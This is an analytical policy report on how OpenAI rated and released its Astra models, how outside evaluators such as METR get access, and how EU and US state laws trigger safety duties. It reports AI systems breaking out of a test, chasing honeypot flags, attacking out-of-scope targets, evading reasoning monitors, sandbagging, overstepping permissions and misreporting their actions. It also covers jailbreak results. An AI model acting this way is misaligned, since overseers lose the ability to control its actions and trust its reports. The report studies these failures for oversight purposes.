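OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model meets the definition of Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

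The announcement led OpenAI to immediately pause any work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and begin monitoring all of the model's agentic uses, including training. The company had already paused some training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. It restarted its large frontier reinforcement learning run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

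More testing settled the question of capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in its training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On that version, Astra took control far more often than Sol while writing much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

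On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's detailed examples came from a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system. A few targets don't establish what a model can do to many, but generalising from them was the cautious choice here, and waiting for proof on power grids and banks would have been unwise.

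After rating Astra Critical, OpenAI had to argue that its safeguards were good enough. On a set of jailbreaks aimed at getting help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That gap probably overstates the improvement in ordinary use because, according to the system card, attacker models wrote the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of those prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to recognise them. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, leaving classifiers and account monitoring to catch those.

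OpenAI also had to show that Astra wouldn't attack anything on its own initiative. It built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents had been working on when they broke out. A model proves it has solved such a task by finding a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI placed a second flag in the software surrounding the test, as a honeypot to catch any model that broke into that software instead of solving the task. Sol went after the second flag in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In another test, an automatic reviewer refused to allow an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

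These results are better than Sol's, but how much they prove is disputed. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra could be faking good behaviour, and that a misaligned model could pass many of these tests even without faking. Transformer raised a similar worry at the launch, because Astra was so often aware of being tested. A capable model might also expect a honeypot based on the year's most famous AI incident. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to explain how the honeypot related to the model's training and to the incident.

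In AISI's simulations, however, Astra attacked out-of-scope software more often than Sol did. OpenAI's honeypot tested whether a model would cheat on a task it found too hard, while AISI tested whether it would attack a third party during a security job. Astra may be less likely than Sol to cheat but more likely to attack third parties. A developer that had run only the honeypot test would have missed the attacks on out-of-scope software.

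OpenAI knew about a further weakness before it released Astra. One of its safeguards reads the model's written reasoning and stops actions that look unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in that reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could score badly on purpose, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. It seemed to behave well without such instructions, but the safeguard has to work even when a model is trying to evade it.

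OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. The safeguards met OpenAI's own standard. Access came in stages. The public got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities, and vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could disrupt ordinary users by flagging legitimate work as misuse, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT may ask the user to approve the flagged action, but when a company uses the model through its own software, the task stops.

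### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, inside ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned the plan. The problem was the model's conduct. It was better than its predecessor at complex tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says it was also less prone to "model laziness", stopping before a job is finished.

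Internal tests found that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, and reached for outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. They also found it less honest about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes it failing to disclose accurately which actions it had and hadn't taken. These faults are worse together because a user who gets a false report can't tell that the model went too far.

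The improvement and the faults may have a common cause. If training rewards a model for finishing difficult jobs, the model may learn to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI's Saachi Jain described a trade-off between the two. A model that stops to ask at every step is safe but not very useful, and customers are likely to notice the interruptions sooner than an overstepped limit.

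The press reports give no rates for either fault and no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the model fell just short or far short, or whether OpenAI would hold the next one to the same standard. The tests also couldn't show how often customers would have run into either fault in real work.

OpenAI said the agent that reached an outside chatbot during training on 20 September was a different model, although people sometimes connect it with the decision. Still, the incident and the pause in training that followed probably made OpenAI less willing to release a model that ignored limits.

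Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. This makes sense if the faults came from the later stages of training. But a model rewarded for passing tests of honest reporting may learn to be honest or may only learn what those tests look like, and OpenAI can't use the same tests to find out which.

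### What OpenAI released next

Four weeks after the Journal's report, OpenAI published a safety card for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the family. The card, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes the tests of whether a model respects warnings and automatic reviewers, the ExploitGym honeypot and a section on deceiving users, so OpenAI was still using much of the set of tests it had introduced for Astra. Repeating the tests makes models easier to compare, but it also gives developers more chances to train towards them, even by accident.

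OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional work and notes that it came out days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. By then, OpenAI had resumed training its strongest models.

The new model seems to have returned to GPT-6 Astra's level at staying within its limits, since the two models' alignment results were mostly similar. But it is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which is close to the second fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, and this time OpenAI went ahead with the release. The omissions may have been milder or rarer than GPT-6.1 Astra's, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without that model's figures.

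thezvi, citing the system card, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for AI self-improvement. The tests behind the rating included finding the cause of failed OpenAI experiments, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip and reducing the time needed to train a small language model. OpenAI worries that such a model could corrupt the company's research, for example by altering evaluation results or adding hidden flaws to research software. If human reviewers missed the damage, it could weaken the safety work on later models.

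Outside testers disagreed on how much the new model had improved. OpenAI's own biology tests showed slightly lower scores on one set of tasks, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. In cybersecurity, AISI placed the model at the frontier, but the testing company Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model detected some of the biology tests and deliberately underperformed, but differences in the tasks could equally explain the disagreement.

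None of this affected the model's ratings in biology and cybersecurity, which stayed at High and Critical. OpenAI already had to protect the model at those levels, so a slightly lower score couldn't relax the required safeguards. The drop in jailbreak resistance was more pressing. Besides changing what the new models refuse, OpenAI planned to limit the version with fewer cyber refusals to a smaller group of users it had approved separately.

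### Did similar results lead to similar decisions?

| Model | Evidence that mattered most | Who produced it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Capability: skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Anthropic, with support from AISI | Selected partners only |
| GPT-5.5 | Safeguards: the launch version blocked known jailbreaks | Red teams working for OpenAI | General release |
| Claude Fable 5 | Safeguards: one technique got through | Amazon researchers | Withdrawn on government orders, then restored |
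| GPT-6 Astra | Capability set the conditions; safeguards and propensity had to meet them | Mainly OpenAI | Staged release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Propensity: exceeding its authority and misreporting its work | OpenAI | No release |

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI had models of roughly equal skill at hacking but made different decisions about release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it thought the model too dangerous, while OpenAI sold its model. Both decisions were consistent with the companies' own rules, since OpenAI's allow the release of a model rated High if its safeguards are good enough, and Anthropic's set no threshold for cyberattacks. By September, OpenAI had publicly released a model that it rated Critical.

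That doesn't necessarily mean standards fell. The public version of Astra had better protections than GPT-5.5, and defenders had had five months to prepare. But competition could have produced the same sequence, with each release making the next look less reckless. The test results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

When evaluators found flaws in safeguards, the more serious flaw seems to have drawn the lighter response. AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and OpenAI patched it and released the model. Amazon found what seems to have been a much narrower flaw in Fable 5, and the public lost access for 19 days. Two differences partly excuse this. OpenAI learned of its flaw before launch and could fix it quietly, while Fable 5 was already in use. Fable 5's underlying model may also have been more dangerous with its safeguards removed. Still, under a consistent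 rule based on the seriousness of the jailbreak, GPT-5.5 would have been treated at least as strictly.

OpenAI's decisions about propensity look more consistent if we assume it compares each model with an earlier one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did better than Sol on OpenAI's own tests, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, with one exception. OpenAI hasn't stated such a rule, and three cases are too few to establish one.

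If it is the rule, it isn't enough to keep risk from rising, because a model that misbehaves as often as its predecessor but is better at hacking can do more damage each time. A newer model that can do twice the damage would have to misbehave half as often to keep the risk the same. The comparison also depends on whose tests OpenAI uses. GPT-6 Astra did worse than Sol on AISI's supply-chain tests, so a company that gave those tests the most weight would have had a reason to hold Astra back too.

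## Who should run the evaluations, and what access do they need?

OpenAI's and AISI's tests gave conflicting results on whether GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it matters whose results a company uses. A developer can test its own model more thoroughly than anyone else because it has versions without filters, training records, and staff who may have used the model for months. But it also has a financial interest in the results, which can push them in different directions. A company can gain from seeming to have a frighteningly capable model, as Altman suggested Anthropic had done with Mythos, but it almost always gains from finding that its safeguards work.

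An outside evaluator has less stake in the result than the developer does, but usually has much less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team can run its existing tests in that time, but if a test fails, it may not be able to find out why, fix the test and run it again. Outsiders also need the developer's consent to test a model before release, and a developer that dislikes their findings can refuse next time.

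### What each kind of access makes possible

Without access before release, outside testers can test only the released product. Its filters hide part of what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few runs to estimate reliably how often a behavior occurs. Testers can still show that the product fails in some way, but only after people have started using it.

Outside testers who can query the model early can find dangerous abilities and jailbreaks while the developer still has time to act. But if the model doesn't show a dangerous ability in a test, they learn little, because it may have refused or a filter may have blocked its answer. Testing a version without refusals or filters rules out those explanations. Testers can also compare the two versions to estimate how much the safeguards contribute.

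A model's visible reasoning helps testers spot refusals and deliberate failures if the reasoning is honest. Testers can't reliably check this by querying the model, because the honesty of its reasoning depends partly on how the developer trained it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes guidance on analysing whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment.

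The next step is partial access to the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Suppose testers want to know how often a model would answer "yes" to a question when it doesn't reason first. With 100 samples, their estimate could be off by about ten percentage points. If they can see the probability the model assigns to "yes", they need only one query. The method is less useful for long answers, because a model can express the same thing in countless ways.

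Testers with full access can study the model's activations and fine-tune it. This lets them check for sandbagging and estimate what a thief could do with stolen weights, neither of which they can do with queries alone.

Access to internal documents and staff lets evaluators check the company's claims as well as its model. In May 2026, METR (2026) used some non-public material to review an Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research. It found, among other faults, that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, but employees may be less frank if a manager is listening. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

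Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels, which also cover information about the model:

- AL1 allows queries and gives minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- AL2 adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information. It might suit a release with a significant jump in ability.
- AL3 gives full access and comprehensive information. It might suit a dramatic advance, or a case in which the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

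Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. By their description of AL3, the deepest level, the release of GPT-6 Astra warranted that access because OpenAI's decision depended on evaluations. Time matters at every level, and some evaluators get more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues also want testers to keep access to older models, because nobody can repeat a test on a model the developer has switched off.

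### How far an auditor relies on the company's word

An evaluator with full access to one model may still have to trust the company about everything else. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. They say AAL-1 matches the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

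An evaluator who queries a model through an interface can't tell whether customers will get the same one. The company may also be using a stronger model internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models trained between July and October 2026. Tests of Anthropic's public products couldn't have shown what those models were doing for its research.

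METR's experience supports assessing whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR also thinks periodic reviews of a company are much more promising for misalignment than reviews of one model at its public release.

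### The evaluators and their terms

AISI and CAISI are government bodies, so neither depends on fees from developers. They still rely on developers' cooperation, and AISI couldn't verify OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Governments also have their own interests. CAISI, for example, is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary was involved in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

METR is a non-profit funded by donations. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens. Apollo Research looks for deception and has worked with OpenAI on training to reduce covert behaviour, so it may evaluate models shaped by a method it helped study. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and Redwood Research in the control of untrustworthy AI. Commercial testers include Irregular, Gray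 Swan and Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business.

What an evaluator can publish varies by agreement, even between agreements with the same company. The table draws on METR's own statements, Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, and two CNA news reports, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

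| Work in 2026 | What the evaluators could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February to March | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | Companies approved the release of non-public evidence but had no editorial control |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some staff | Public summary only; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions |
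| METR on AI research at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had done so |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment report, October | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review |
| SecureBio on Anthropic's biological and chemical risks, October | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic's approval needed |
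| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto; Anthropic could require narrow redactions, which METR could criticise |

Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact in the October review, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept their conclusions. Even an unused veto may lead evaluators to soften a draft before the company sees it. And if a company does veto a review, the public may never learn that the review existed.

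### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman backed the idea for OpenAI. By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR staff office space, company computers and access to internal systems. The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it will try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it.

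Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is imperfect, as the company admits. A bank can't choose or dismiss its regulator, while Anthropic chose METR and made the arrangement voluntarily. Amodei has since proposed putting embedded evaluators into law.

OpenAI tried something similar before the September pledges. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the company's devices never left the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

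The main advantage of embedding evaluators inside a company is timing. They can examine a model during training and internal use, when it may already be able to cause harm, and can see evidence before the company has chosen what to report. An outsider who receives a finished model a week before launch can do neither.

### METR's redacted report

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which shows what evaluators can learn from inside access and how little of that may reach the public. The assessment took 11 weeks and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, says the assessment began before the embedded programme and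 is separate from it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that another expert might plausibly have interpreted much of this evidence differently.

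The evidence readers can see is weaker. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. These figures make some acceleration likely, but readers who want to know whether it reached twofold have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that isn't public.

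If AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, the company may have crossed its threshold for automated research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of this claim. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

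The uncertainty was too large to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report would have had much less reason to question Anthropic's conclusion.

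McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That could well be true, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

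The newer embedded terms should help, since they limit redactions to narrow categories set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may also state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. But Anthropic considers training methods and computing power sensitive, so some of the evidence missing in November might still be missing. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with its own experts could then check METR's interpretation without revealing sensitive details to competitors.

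### Can these evaluators be independent enough?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with them. It could also let a developer quietly hire several evaluators and publish only the most favourable report. If a model is dangerous and each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing this, hiring three in this way raises the chance of a false all-clear from 30% to about 66% (1 − 0.7³), assuming the evaluators' errors are independent. Requiring every engagement to end in some publication would remove most of this advantage.

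METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, which is real evidence of its independence. In May it concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, and in November it said that the company's public report had understated the acceleration. In both cases, though, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. A disagreement over whether Anthropic should withhold a profitable model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

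Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest but leaves others. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The two main papers on access and auditing share two authors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work or influence if companies adopted its proposals. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. For groups funded by donations, the disclosure would need to cover donors who own shares in the companies under review.

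A shared background can cause errors even if everyone is honest. Two teams that search separately for flaws in a monitoring system can use their overlap to estimate how many exist:

total flaws ≈ (flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B) / flaws found by both

If two teams find ten and eight flaws, with four in common, the estimated total is 20 (10 × 8 ÷ 4). Together they have found 14, so about six probably remain. But if the teams learned the same methods and look in the same places, they might have seven in common. The estimate would then be about 11, the same number they have found, and the system would appear to have no flaws left. A second evaluator therefore adds most when its people have a different background from the first's, such as a government security agency or a commercial hacking firm.

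Developers worry more about leaks. Evaluators who can see the model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size, and those who can study its filters learn how to get around them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and probed its systems in May, when they tried once to reach internal data and failed. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the developer's premises and equipment, as they did at OpenAI. METR also keeps its embedded team's work from colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. These precautions don't stop people from remembering what they have seen, but developers already accept that risk when employees leave for competitors.

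The shortage of evaluators may be the hardest problem to solve. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed, but he still prefers the arrangement to having none.

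The shortage also makes rules that protect independence harder to apply. The people best able to spot a misleading training record have often worked at a frontier developer, and a long waiting period would exclude them while their knowledge is still current. A shorter period, combined with a ban on reviewing a former employer, would exclude fewer of them. But it would not address evaluators who hope to join the company they are reviewing, so Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before evaluators can join a company as well as after they leave one.

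## Which laws already scale duties, and what triggers them?

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders evaluate their models. Four enacted laws, in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, require some safety work and put the heaviest duties on companies that develop the most powerful models. All four identify those models mainly by training compute. Once a law covers a model, the model's capabilities matter more, but the developer largely decides which test results count as dangerous.

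### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took at least 10²³ FLOP, it can generate language, images or video, and it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

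The EU AI Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model is in this class if evaluation with suitable technical tools shows that it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal test is therefore capability, but the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets it.

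Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the test, or after the provider learns that the model will. A company that has planned a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP already knows its model will meet the test, so it may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

When the provider notifies the Commission, it can try to rebut the classification by showing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the heavier duties apply. The provider therefore has to prove the absence of systemic risk, which is the kind of conclusion that evaluations support least well. The easiest case would probably be a model that used compute inefficiently and is clearly weaker than others already on the market.

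The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. As adopted in 2024, these include the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and people use it. A panel of independent experts can start this process by alerting the Commission's AI Office if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level (Springlex, *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, 2024). After designation, a provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and needs new reasons.

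Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act doesn't set an evaluation score at which a model counts as dangerous. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be defined in terms of model capability, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Signatories may also take propensities into account.

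The Code requires every signatory to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore needs tiers for cyberattacks even if its own safety framework, like Anthropic's, has no threshold for them. But the signatory decides where each tier begins.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the three American state laws gives a regulator a similar power to make a provider withdraw a dangerous model.

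The Act's compute threshold is meant to change as training becomes more efficient. One recital (an explanatory passage), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the figure as an initial threshold that capability benchmarks should supplement. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the figure was still 10²⁵.

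### California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work from pretraining to later stages.

Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it on release, including its intended uses and the languages it supports. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

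A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. It must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and describe how involved outside evaluators were.

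Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. This duty can cover a model the company never plans to release, like the one mainly involved in the Hugging Face break-in, if it was trained with enough compute.

SB 53 doesn't ban companies from releasing a model that does alarmingly well on a test. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement or doesn't report an incident. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers have some of the duties, but the civil penalties section doesn't apply to them.

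The law limits catastrophic risk to the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal closely directs the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although developers designed many of the safeguards discussed earlier to stop that kind of misuse.

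It's also unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody was reported hurt, and the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion to count as a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can trigger a report without any such harm, but only if its behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation of hacking skill, and lawyers could argue over whether that evaluation was designed to elicit what they did.

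By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine who is covered. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These criteria favour compute over capability evaluations. The legislature would have to enact any change the department recommends.

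*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management, while the government gets evidence to check their claims. The report describes this as a critical first step, but argues that California still needs to strengthen independent assessment and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists which companies to cover among the questions California has to settle as it implements the law.

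### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's compute and revenue triggers and most of its duties, but differs mainly in administration. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

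New York also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which might discourage the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' policies. The new office can write rules to implement the law and may consider requiring more reporting. California's law gives no comparable power to add reporting duties, so New York may find it easier than California to ask for better evidence about evaluations.

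Illinois passed the third of these laws, SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, describes it as adding to a patchwork of state rules. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) instead describes an emerging common regulatory model. The second description fits the triggers better, since a company covered in one state will usually be covered in the other two if it operates in them.

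Illinois differs mainly in requiring a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that fails to have an audit faces the same penalties as for breaking the framework, $1 million and then $3 million.

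An earlier version of California's SB 53, analysed by the California State Assembly, would also have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires large developers only to describe their use of outside assessors. Illinois will require audits two years earlier than the California draft would have, despite the shortage of qualified evaluators.

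The audit tests the company's compliance more than the model's safety. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose information but doesn't tell investors which shares to buy. If a company sets the hacking threshold in its framework too high, an auditor could still truthfully report that the company had followed the framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own criteria, so they could challenge the threshold.

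A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks apart, and the two models had different results for jailbreak resistance and honest reporting. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and that an audit's findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

### The federal government

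The US has no federal equivalent of these state laws. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to stop them from hacking or otherwise getting into systems they shouldn't.
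- An internal team checks that the controls work and sees that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

The Accord contains no compute or revenue threshold and applies to companies because they signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. Signatories could therefore keep their promises while running quite different tests.

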